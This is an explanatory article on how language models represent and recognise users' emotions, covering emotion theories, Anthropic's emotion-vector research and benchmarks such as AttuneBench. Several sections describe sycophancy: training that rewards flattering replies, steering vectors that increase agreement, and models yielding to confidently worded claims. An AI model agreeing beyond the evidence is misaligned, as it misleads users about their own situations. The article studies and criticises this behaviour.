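# How AI systems learn about people's emotions and relationships from conversation

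## What does it mean to understand how someone feels and relates to others?

People tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their feelings, quarrels and partners, and ask what to make of them. To reply usefully, an assistant has to estimate what the person feels and how the people in the story treat each other. Computer scientists were working on such estimates long before these assistants existed, in a field named after *Affective Computing* (1997), a book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Picard proposed that engineers give computers the ability to recognise and express emotions, and in some cases to "have" them (the quotation marks are hers). She defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". In a later article, *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010), she dated the definition to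 1995 and recalled that people used to find the idea ludicrous. Such research is now ordinary. For example, Chen (2026), in *Modeling Empathy and Human Conversation Dynamics*, built a collection of 106,000 empathetic dialogues for training language models.

In one of Picard's examples, a colleague is late for an important engagement and cannot be reached. The person waiting goes from puzzlement to anger, and wavers between wondering whether she is all right and wanting to kill her. A similar, invented case shows the difficulty an assistant faces. Late at night, Dana writes to an assistant that her partner Sam read her message at nine and had not answered by midnight, and that the same thing happened after their last argument. She adds that she is not upset and only finds it rude.

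She may be angry, hurt or worried, or she may feel just as she says. Sam may be punishing her, or may have fallen asleep.

### Feelings, expressions and moods

An emotional state is what a person feels at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear to separate the feeling from what usually accompanies it. The hiker judges the bear dangerous, the heart speeds up, the feeling is unpleasant, the eyes widen, the legs prepare to run and attention narrows to the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential to fear. The widened eyes express the fear, and an outsider can see or read only such expressions.

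*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on faces, where the link between expression and emotion ought to be strongest. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough to diagnose an emotion from a face. One study in the review used home videos of children aged four to seven playing a computer maze that ends with a sudden screaming face. Only 38% of them made the wide-eyed gasp that is supposed to signal fear. The same facial movement can also have other meanings. When Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea looked at a scowling face, they called it angry 29% of the time and interpreted it as wanting to avoid company 50% of the time.

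Barrett and colleagues distinguish forward inference, from a cause to its effect, from reverse inference, from an effect back to its cause. A strong forward inference can accompany a weak reverse one, as Sam's silence shows. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Sam is angry on 10 evenings out of 100 and leaves a message unanswered on 6 of them. On the other 90 evenings, Sam leaves a message unanswered 18 times because of tiredness or distraction. Anger makes silence three times as likely, but Sam is angry on only 6 of the 24 silent evenings. A recent argument would make anger a more likely explanation, but Dana has not said whether she and Sam argued this time.

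Moods differ from emotional states in duration and, on most accounts, in having no particular object. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Emotions* gives an hour as the usual limit for an emotion and treats anything much longer as more likely a mood or a disorder. Duration alone is a poor test, since most people would count grief as an emotion even though it lasts far longer than an hour. Whether the feeling has an object is a more useful test, because anger is about something, whereas a person can feel low or elated about nothing in particular (some philosophers reply that a mood is about the world as a whole). If Dana has been irritable since Monday, Sam's silence may just be what she happens to be irritated by tonight.

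Dana's reaction to a particular reply is also distinct from her feelings about Sam. If the assistant writes that Sam is treating her badly, she may feel vindicated, but that small pleasure is about the reply and is weak evidence of how she feels about Sam. The distinction matters because reactions to replies are the easiest evidence for developers to collect.

### Four accounts of emotion

Neither philosophers nor psychologists have agreed on what an emotion is. This matters here because a machine would need to detect different things under each account.

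According to the theory of basic emotions, which Ekman (1992) set out in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, emotions evolved to deal with fundamental life tasks, and each has its own signal, physiology and typical triggers. In this theory, all emotions start quickly, end soon and are involuntary. Ekman argued that the evidence supported six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which people in dozens of countries match photographs of faces to a short list of emotion words, and they agree to a significant degree. Critics object that the short list inflates agreement and that actors posed the faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which covers two studies in northern Tanzania, reports little evidence of universal perception. However, in a 2014 survey of emotion scientists that Barrett and colleagues cite, 119 of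 149 respondents saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. If Ekman is right, a machine should be able to identify an emotion from its bodily signals and output one label from a fixed list. Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service for analysing faces in video, offered eight labels, including "neutral". For Dana the label would probably be anger, although a typed message contains none of those bodily signals.

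Valence and arousal replace the list with two scales, valence for how pleasant the emotion is and arousal for how activated the person is. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words around a circle on these two axes, with "excited" in the pleasant and activated quarter and "lethargic" in the unpleasant and inactive one. People are always somewhere on the circle, even when nobody would say they were having an emotion. A machine built on this account would output two numbers and could track them through a conversation as Dana calms down or works herself up. But anger and fear are almost side by side on Russell's circle, both unpleasant and activated, so an assistant could not tell from the numbers whether Dana is furious with Sam or frightened of losing Sam, which call for quite different replies.

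Appraisal theories can make that distinction. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, and it shapes the emotion that follows. Richard Lazarus listed six questions that an appraisal answers: whether the event bears on the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how it involves the person's sense of self, who deserves blame or credit, whether the person can cope, and what is likely to happen next. Anger goes with a slight, fear with a danger, and sadness with a loss. A machine using this approach would try to infer Dana's answers to these questions before naming an emotion, if it named one at all. Human observers may work in the same order. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the claim that people first infer individual appraisals from a face, then use those to judge the emotion category. The approach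 suits text because people often write their appraisals down. The word "rude", for example, expresses the appraisal that Sam is to blame for breaking a norm. The approach's weak point is the claim that appraisals cause emotions, for which Barrett and colleagues find very little evidence. When people report their appraisals, they may be describing what would make an emotion appropriate rather than what produced it.

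On the constructed account, which Lisa Feldman Barrett has done most to develop, people assemble an emotion on the spot from ingredients that are not specific to emotion, so there is no signature to find. One ingredient is the pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated feeling that Russell's circle describes. Another is a concept, so being afraid means categorising an agitated, unpleasant state as fear. A machine would have to learn which concepts Dana uses and how she applies them in situations like this one, and the same words from somebody else could mean something different. The account fits the variability that Barrett and colleagues found in faces. Critics object that it confuses having an emotion with naming it, would leave infants and animals without emotions, and makes it impossible for adults to be wrong about their own.

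If Dana has not categorised her state as being upset, then on a strict reading of the constructed account she is not upset, and an assistant that tells her she is upset is wrong. On Ekman's account, she could be angry without having noticed. No experiment has settled which account is right, so a system that overrules what people say about their feelings is relying on a disputed account.

### How two people act on each other

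Relational dynamics are the recurring ways people act on and respond to each other. One of the best studied is the demand/withdraw pattern, in which one partner presses for change, criticises or blames, while the other goes quiet, avoids the issue or leaves the room. *Examining the Effects of Couples' Real-Time Stress and Coping Processes* cites earlier research that links this pattern to distress and breakups.

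*The Role of Communication in Romantic Attachment and Relationship Satisfaction* (Lefebvre, Brassard and colleagues, 2026) followed 263 Canadian couples for a year. Each partner rated, from 1 to 9, how likely both of them were to behave in various ways when a problem came up, and the researchers averaged the two partners' ratings into a score for the couple. Partners who feared rejection or disliked closeness at the start tended to be in couples with more demand/withdraw three months later, and those couples tended to be less satisfied at the end of the year. These are correlations, and the people who dropped out were already less satisfied at the start, so the study cannot show that demand/withdraw lowers satisfaction. Its method is still instructive because it treats the pattern as a property of the couple and uses both partners' accounts. Lefebvre and colleagues also note that earlier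 studies conflict on whether women usually do the demanding, which is a reason not to guess the roles from gender.

Sam has now gone silent twice, which looks like the withdrawing half of the pattern. Nothing Dana has written shows the demanding half, since her message at nine may have been a demand for an apology or a question about milk. Even if the pattern is there, each partner can sincerely describe their own behavior as a response to the other's. Sam could blame the silence on Dana's pressing, while Dana could say she presses because Sam goes quiet. An assistant that hears only from Dana has only her account of the relationship.

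### What a system could be right about

Claims that an AI system "understands" feelings tend to run together three separate targets.

A self-report is a person's own statement of what they feel or felt. Dana's self-report is that she is not upset. A system gets the self-report right if it predicts what she would say about herself, whether or not she is being candid.

An observer label is an emotion or relationship category assigned by someone other than the person it describes. If five strangers read Dana's message and four choose "hurt", then "hurt" is the observer label, and a system that outputs "hurt" agrees with those four. This agreement doesn't prove that the label is accurate, though it is easy to mistake for proof. Barrett and colleagues point out that a group can consistently believe something false, and that every experiment on emotion so far has relied at some point on human judgment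 about which emotion was present. No instrument measures the emotion independently, so no one can check the strangers' answers against such a measurement.

The cause of the behaviour is the reason Sam did not answer, or the reason Dana is writing to an assistant at midnight. Dana may not know this cause, and the strangers do not. If Sam fell asleep holding the phone, then "Sam is avoiding me" is false, no matter how many readers find it plausible. Asking Sam would help a good deal, though Sam's answer would be another self-report.

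A system can succeed on one of these and fail on the others. For example, it could agree completely with the strangers but contradict Dana and be wrong about Sam.

### How a language model learns to reply

An assistant like Dana's is a language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. The model assigns probabilities to each next word or part of a word, and its internal parameters are adjusted to give the one that actually came next a higher probability. Training this way on novels, news and advice forums gives the model many associations between situations and feelings. Some of these take the form of emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to emotion concepts. The model learns all this from text, without access to anyone's emotional state. It learns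 what people write about unanswered messages, and they probably write more about the ones that turned out to matter than about those that went unanswered because a partner had gone to bed.

A pretrained model continues text, and the continuation may not be a good answer. In a common next step, people or other graders compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which gives every reply a score. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that graders will pick the higher-scoring reply. The language model then generates replies, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process adds information about how graders react to replies, but the grader is usually not Dana and has no way to find out about Sam.

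This can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the evidence supports. Suppose one reply tells Dana that Sam is being cruel and that she deserves better, and another asks whether Sam might have fallen asleep. If graders tend to choose the first, the preference model will score such replies higher, and training will produce more of them. An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by saying that it is unpleasant to wait three hours for an answer. But if it agrees that Sam did it as a punishment, it goes beyond what Dana has reported. Her statement that she is not upset is a harder case. She is better placed than anyone else to know, so an assistant that takes her word for it may be agreeing only as much as the evidence supports.

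## How does a language model represent a person's emotions?

What people write next depends partly on what they feel. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the examples of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a character consumed by guilt, who makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting such text, and inferring the feelings behind it helps, just as much when a novelist invented them as when they were real. If Dana were a character in a novel, "Sam can sleep on the sofa" would be a more likely next line if she were furious than if she were worried, so a model that had inferred her fury from earlier pages would predict that line better.

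There is reason to expect a language model to represent emotions, and researchers can check by examining its internal activity. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called its activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts. A probe measures how far a token's activations lie along one of these directions.

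In an early project of this kind, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted an open-source model's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which are all fairly stable. A dashboard beside the chat displayed the estimates in real time, and users could change them to alter the model's behaviour. Users appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them spot biased behaviour. The dashboard left out emotion, which is harder to display because it can change from one sentence to the next.

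### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They built their emotion vectors in five steps.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had Claude write 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as discovering that a partner has been taking secret phone calls. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue and thoughts.
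3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged these results over all the stories for an emotion, then subtracted the mean across emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
5. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which these varied most (enough to cover half the variance), and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

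If *m* is the average activation for one emotion and *M* is the mean across all 171 emotions, the raw vector is *v* = *m* − *M*. For each neutral direction *u* (of length one), the last step subtracts (*v* · *u*)*u*, the part of *v* that lies along *u*.

The finished vectors roughly reproduce Russell's circle. The direction in which they differ most accounts for 26% of their variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second such direction correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a pretrained Google model with no training as an assistant. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, though Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it appeared only with the full set of emotions and in the later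 layers. The valence result supports the idea that predicting text is enough to produce this structure. But some of the structure comes from vocabulary alone, since a valence correlation of 0.48 was already present in the fixed list of numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before any layer processes the text.

### Meaning or vocabulary?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on 12 prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. One prompt, in which the user's dog of fourteen years had died that morning, activated the "sad" vector. Another, in which a coworker had won a promotion for a project the user had built, activated the "angry" vector. Most of the other prompts also activated the vector for the emotion they implied.

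This evidence is weaker than it looks. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried a similar task with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging these vectors over a story discards the word order, so "Sam left Dana" and "Dana left Sam" have the same average. The stories, which another researcher had generated with Anthropic's prompt, covered 12 emotions. Barenholtz could still identify the right emotion from the averages 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a uniform guess. This is possible because a story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still contain many words that usually accompany it.

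Prompts in which only a number changes are much harder to explain in this way. In one, the user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In another version, the user feels great, is no longer in pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made no clear difference in the early layers, but it made the "terrified" vector more active in the late layers. The model had apparently combined the number with the name of the drug. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test this result and that it is better evidence about the model itself.

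### What steering shows about cause

A probe might detect something that a model computes but never uses. To rule this out, researchers add a vector to the model's activations as it runs and see whether the output changes, a method called steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues first asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while formatting data into tables scored 1,374. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

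In an experiment closer to Dana's conversation, a user claims that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, Claude suggested that the user was remembering the predictions that came true and forgetting the others. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and told the user not to be afraid. Subtracting the vector made the reply blunter. In a wider set of sycophancy tests, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting it made replies harsher. Whether an assistant agrees that Sam is cruel could therefore depend partly on how active the "loving" vector is as it replies.

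These experiments changed the model's own choices and replies. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) provides evidence that emotion vectors also affect how a model reads other people. It covers models that take both text and images. In one of them, steering changed the emotion the model reported for 47% of images but changed the reported gender for only 2%. Vectors derived from text and from images had similar effects.

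Steering shows that changing a vector is enough to change the output. It is weaker evidence of how much the vector contributes without steering, partly because strong steering can take the model far outside its normal operation. In a separate experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded raters all agreed that steering between joy and anger had shifted the tone as intended, but steering towards anger also reduced the text to garbled profanity.

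### Whose emotion is it?

When someone writes that their dog has died, a sympathetic reply is sad too, so an active "sad" vector could represent the emotion in the message or in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts where the two emotions should differ. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure it's nothing. Vector readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings at the last token before the reply. The later readings also predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87 against 0.59). The readings for the dog and back-pain prompts came from this later position, so they may reflect the coming reply more than the user's feelings.

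Measurements taken on the user's own words can also be misleading about what the user feels. When the user who had taken 8,000 milligrams wrote about feeling great, the "terrified" vector was already more active within the message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the user expressed.

The vectors are also local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current words or the next few. They do not by themselves keep track of a person's emotional state over time. If Dana complained about Sam and then asked for a pasta recipe, the "angry" vector could become less active during the recipe question even if she was still furious.

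The model can recover the earlier emotion through attention. As it processes each token, it compares that token with the earlier ones, weights them, and draws information mostly from those with the largest weights. If Dana mentions the quarrel again after the recipe, attention can bring back what the model computed during her complaint. Sofroniew and colleagues saw this in 16 scenarios in which two people had different emotions and were then mentioned again. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. So a model can keep Dana's feelings apart from those she attributes to Sam without representing both all the time.

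The researchers also looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion continuously, even when the speaker was hiding it. They trained one on five kinds of invented dialogue. On dialogues it had not seen, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. However, when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the invented dialogues. The model might still represent a speaker's emotion continuously in a form that this sort of probe cannot detect.

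In a further set of dialogues, the researchers varied the emotions of the human and the assistant independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party's emotion. The same pattern appeared when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no directions reserved for the user. The directions for the other party also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so a reading of Dana's emotion taken while the assistant is replying may partly reflect the assistant's response to that emotion.

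### Emotion trees and biases

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, studied the words that models predict rather than emotion vectors. They took 5,000 sentences written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each. They then recorded the probability that the tested model gave each of 135 emotion words as the next word.

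For every pair of words, the researchers multiplied the two words' probabilities in each sentence and added up the products. The total is high when the model gives both words high probabilities in the same sentences. They then divided each pair's total by the sum of all the totals for one of its words. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "joy" accounts for 40% of the sum for "optimism", but "optimism" accounts for only 5% of the sum for "joy". Joy then usually accompanies optimism but often occurs without it, so the method places "optimism" beneath "joy" in the tree if 40% exceeds a chosen threshold.

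GPT-2, a small and old model, produced no meaningful tree. Three of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, produced trees that grew larger and deeper with model size. The trees' resemblance to a wheel of emotions drawn up by psychologists improved less steadily. On one measure, the correlations were 0.38, 0.64 and 0.51, from the smallest model to the largest.

Okawa and colleagues also asked the largest Llama to name the emotion in 2,700 scenarios written by GPT-4o. It chose the exact word only 15.2% of the time, but it was right 87.1% of the time when the researchers sorted the words into six broad groups. They then had it answer as particular kinds of people by adding phrases such as "As a low-income person". It tended to label negative emotions "shame" when answering as an Asian person and "guilt" when answering as a Hindu. When answering as a physically disabled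 person, it wrongly labelled 26.5% of all emotions "frustration".

Some of these errors resembled human ones. Among 60 people recruited online, Black participants were more likely to interpret fear as anger, and women to interpret anger as fear. The model made the same mistakes when answering as a Black person or as a woman, though less strongly. Overall, women were more accurate than men, but the model was less accurate when answering as a woman than when answering as a man. The comparison is rough because only 16 participants were Black and everyone had to choose from six words. The study also tested only the model's predictions of how members of a group would label a scene, not whether it misreads messages from them.

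### Does representing an emotion make the model right?

The "angry" vector takes its label from stories that Claude was asked to write about angry characters, and no real person reported being angry at any stage. Hollowell read 300 of the stories regenerated for the replication and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, but those judgments are an observer's labels for fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that vectors built from such stories may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. If Dana becomes brief and polite when she is angry, a vector averaged over 1,200 angry characters may miss her anger.

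Having one direction for each emotion also fits Ekman's account better than the constructed account, on which anger has no fixed signature. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes the related objection that such consistent representations are hard to reconcile with evidence that the brain signature of a human emotion varies.

The readings are also imprecise. For each of Gemma's vectors, Hollowell found the token in a large collection of text that activated it most strongly. In 52.6% of cases, this was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, a blank space or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages generally suited the emotion, but a dashboard that highlighted one word as the source of Dana's fear would often highlight the wrong one. Closely related emotions were also hard to tell apart. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 most activating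 passages.

Claude could represent Dana's statement that she is not upset in more than one way. Its late layers take account of negation, so "not feeling" an emotion leaves that emotion's vector close to zero, and her statement should weaken the "upset" reading. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found a representation of characters who stay outwardly calm when they would ordinarily show anger, and her message might activate that too. Neither representation is evidence of whether she is untroubled or hiding her anger. Steering doesn't help to decide, because a vector that strongly influences the reply can still be wrong about Dana and make the reply worse.

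Even a better probe could not distinguish a furious person from a mildly annoyed one if both had word-for-word the same conversation with an assistant. The model would receive the same text from both and so compute the same activations. If the probe detected fury in those activations, it would be wrong about the mildly annoyed person. A friend who saw only the text would have the same problem. To find out how often a model's readings are right, researchers have to compare them with what people say they felt.

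## How accurately do models recognise what a user feels?

Researchers have more often checked models against an answer key than against people's own reports of what they feel. The key usually comes from an emotional-intelligence exam that psychologists wrote for humans. In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

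### Exams with an answer key

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies, many of whom were students.

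| Exam | What the test-taker chooses | Where the key comes from | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a character most likely feels, or its cause | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions a character feels | Cues that theory and earlier research link to each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for a character in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
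| GECo Regulation | Two helpful thoughts about a problem at work | A list of helpful and unhelpful strategies | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What to do about someone else's emotion at work | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% |

Only the first two exams are about recognising a feeling, and the models' lead is smallest on those, at 18 points each. The others test knowledge of what to do about a feeling. For example, one question describes a colleague who starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting, as he tells you he has been dismissed.

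Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since the full lists for the first three exams are available online. Memorisation is less likely to explain the 86% on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 could also write new versions of the exams. When 467 people took the new and old versions, the two were equally difficult on average, although some new exams were much easier or harder than the originals.

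A high score shows that a model can identify the emotion that usually goes with a situation. Alfonso is fictional, so the answer key gives the emotion that the theory predicts. A real Alfonso might have been fond of the supervisor or afraid of the replacement. Schlegel and colleagues note that real conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete, and that people in other cultures might not accept the same answers.

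These exams may also measure general ability more than anything specific to emotion. Paech (2023) built EQ-Bench, in which a model reads a dialogue and predicts how strongly a character feels various emotions. Models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Another benchmark paper, *EmoBench*, argues that earlier tests reused datasets in which the emotion is often explicit and some labels are wrong.

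### Conversations labelled by the people who had them

In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) used self-reports instead of an answer key. They recruited eleven adults in the United States, who held a total of 200 conversations with AI models. For each conversation, the software randomly chose one of 50 topics, such as debt, siblings or breakups, and assigned one of eight models without naming it. Participants talked about their own lives for at least five exchanges.

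Participants described their feelings using the 20 words of a standard mood questionnaire called PANAS. They rated all 20 words from 1 to 7 before and after each conversation. During the conversation, they could tag any turn with one or more of the words to mark a shift in mood or a strong feeling, and they reviewed these tags afterwards. They also answered questions about each of the model's replies and compared each reply with two alternatives.

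The researchers then gave the conversations to eleven other models, most of them leading models in early 2026. Each model read the conversations one turn at a time, without seeing later turns, and predicted the participant's tags and judgments.

*How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, the project's results site, quotes a participant with diagnosed anxiety who had started dating young. The participant was scared by a TikTok comment that said couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce. The participant tagged this message with two emotions. A model could easily identify fear, which is explicit in the message, but it would have to infer the other emotion.

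The basic measure of emotion recognition is an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching tags divided by the total number of tags from the participant and the model. If a participant tags "scared" and "nervous" while the model predicts "scared", "upset" and "distressed", there is one match among five tags, so F1 is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. Ten of the eleven models averaged between 0.133 and 0.141, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 0.106. The models found between 16% and 25% of the participants' tags. Their F1 scores did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, so the scores don't establish which model recognises emotions best.

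### Partial credit for a near miss

Exact matching is harsh with this list of words. The list contains both "scared" and "afraid", so a model that picks the wrong one gets no credit. It also lacks "sad", "angry", "hurt" and "lonely". If Dana felt hurt by Sam's silence, she would have to choose a word like "upset" or "distressed", and a model would have to guess which one she chose.

Lubrano and colleagues therefore also gave partial credit based on valence and arousal. They took each word's position on the two scales from an existing dictionary of ratings. If *d* is the distance between two words and *D* is the largest distance between any two of the 20 words, the credit is

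similarity = 1 − *d* / *D*, where *d* = √((difference in valence)² + (difference in arousal)²).

In this example with invented coordinates, Dana tags "scared", which has a valence of 0.20 and an arousal of 0.80, and *D* is 0.80. If a model guesses "afraid", at 0.17 and 0.84, the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the credit is 1 − 0.05/0.80, or about 0.94. If it guesses "proud", at 0.84 and 0.80, the distance is 0.64 and the credit is 0.20.

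This solves the problem of synonyms but brings back the weakness of Russell's circle, where fear and anger are almost side by side. If "hostile" were at 0.26 and 0.72, it would be only 0.10 from "scared", and a model that mistook Dana's fear for hostility would score 0.88.

Even with partial credit, the models' average scores ranged from only 0.227 (Mistral Large) to 0.278 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). A single wrong guess for the right general kind of emotion would score far higher, so the number of tags probably explains some of the lost marks. Tagging was optional, and a model loses marks for naming an emotion that the participant felt but did not tag.

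A small pilot with human readers also suggests that the models' low scores are partly due to the difficulty of the task. Three people read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' tags. Their F1 scores were between 0.168 and 0.192, slightly above the best model's 0.141, although the model was scored on all 200 conversations. On average, two readers agreed on only 22.5% of the tags that either of them chose for a turn. Seven conversations are too few to establish how well people can do this.

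### Where recognition was worse

Five of the eleven participants reported at least one mental-health diagnosis, which in this study included autism and ADHD as well as anxiety and depression. The models' partial-credit scores averaged 0.202 in these participants' conversations and 0.310 in the others', and all eleven models did worse with the diagnosed group. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, a post from one of the two companies behind the project, calls this worrying because a misreading could harm these users most.

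The cause is unclear. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the PANAS words suit these participants' feelings less well, in which case the questionnaire would be part of the cause. The diagnosed participants may also have used the tags differently, and there were only five of them, so one person's habits could change the group's average considerably. However, the models were better at judging the assistant's behaviour in conversations with participants who had anxiety or depression (0.878) than in conversations with people without a diagnosis (0.837).

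Romantic relationships were the hardest of the ten topic groups in AttuneBench, which combines its main measures into a score out of 100, with emotion recognition counting for 24%. Averaged over the models, the score was 49.7 for romantic relationships, 51.6 for physical health, the next hardest, and 53.3 for politics, the easiest. The gap is small but consistent, with romance the worst topic for ten of the eleven models. It also had the lowest emotion scores. As possible reasons, Lubrano and colleagues mention that such relationships are complex and that participants may have been more guarded about them. If people do hold back, an assistant would have the same difficulty with Dana, who says little about the argument in her message and nothing about her own part in it.

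Extra information about the person did not help most models. In one version of the test, each model also received the participant's mood ratings from before the conversation and a psychological profile covering personality, wellbeing, and symptoms of depression, anxiety and poor sleep. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gained 1.1 points on the combined score, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 0.9. This is weak evidence that profiles are useless, because this version used only 25 conversations. The published changes also compare the average over those 25 with the average over all 200, so a real benefit could be hidden if the 25 were harder.

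Emotion scores were highest in the middle third of a conversation and then fell back to about where they had started, so more conversation did not steadily improve them.

All these results depend on a small and uneven sample. Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, while one supplied two. Everyone was a native English speaker, and nobody verified the diagnoses. Some participants described past events as if they were happening now, so a tag might record a remembered feeling rather than a current one. Most conversations lasted five or six exchanges, partly because labelling each one took so much work. The participants were also paid to discuss an assigned topic, unlike Dana, who writes because something is bothering her.

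### Agreeing with a confident claim

The phrasing of a question can also change how a model reads someone's feelings. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (Oram, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, all small or older models. It used 1,195 dialogues between a person seeking help and a supporter, each labelled with the help-seeker's emotion. Most of the dialogues were machine-written and then checked by people.

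The researchers first had each model write an exaggerated and a weakened version of the label. In one of their examples, "aimless and unfulfilled" became "existentially void, directionless, and engulfed in chronic emptiness" in the exaggerated version and "uncertain about direction at times" in the weakened one. They then showed the same model the dialogue and put the altered emotion to it in three ways:

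1. as a neutral question, asking whether the seeker is feeling this
2. as a tentative claim, saying that the seeker looks to be feeling this and asking whether the model agrees
3. as a confident claim, saying that the seeker is clearly feeling this and asking whether the model agrees

Two students classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The researchers counted disagreement as correct because they regarded both altered versions as false. All three models disagreed less often when the claim was worded more confidently. Claude did best on the exaggerated versions. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral did poorly on these when they were stated as claims rather than asked as questions, and all three models did poorly on the weakened versions.

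The result for the weakened versions is hard to interpret. Someone who feels aimless and unfulfilled probably is uncertain about direction at times, so agreeing isn't clearly a mistake, and Oram and colleagues concede in a footnote that the weakened emotion may be compatible with the original. The effect of phrasing is better evidence, because the dialogue and the proposed emotion were the same at all three levels. The drop in disagreement must therefore come from the wording, and it looks like sycophancy towards whoever is asking. If a friend of Dana's pasted her messages into one of these models and wrote that she was clearly heartbroken, the model would be more likely to agree than if the friend had asked whether she was.

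### Knowing which response a person wants

Even if an assistant correctly recognises that Dana is afraid of losing Sam, it still has to decide how to respond. She might want to vent, to work out why the silence bothers her so much, to get help with a message to Sam, or to calm down enough to sleep. Any of these would fit the same fear, and which one she wants depends on other things, such as what she has already tried and how she likes people to talk to her.

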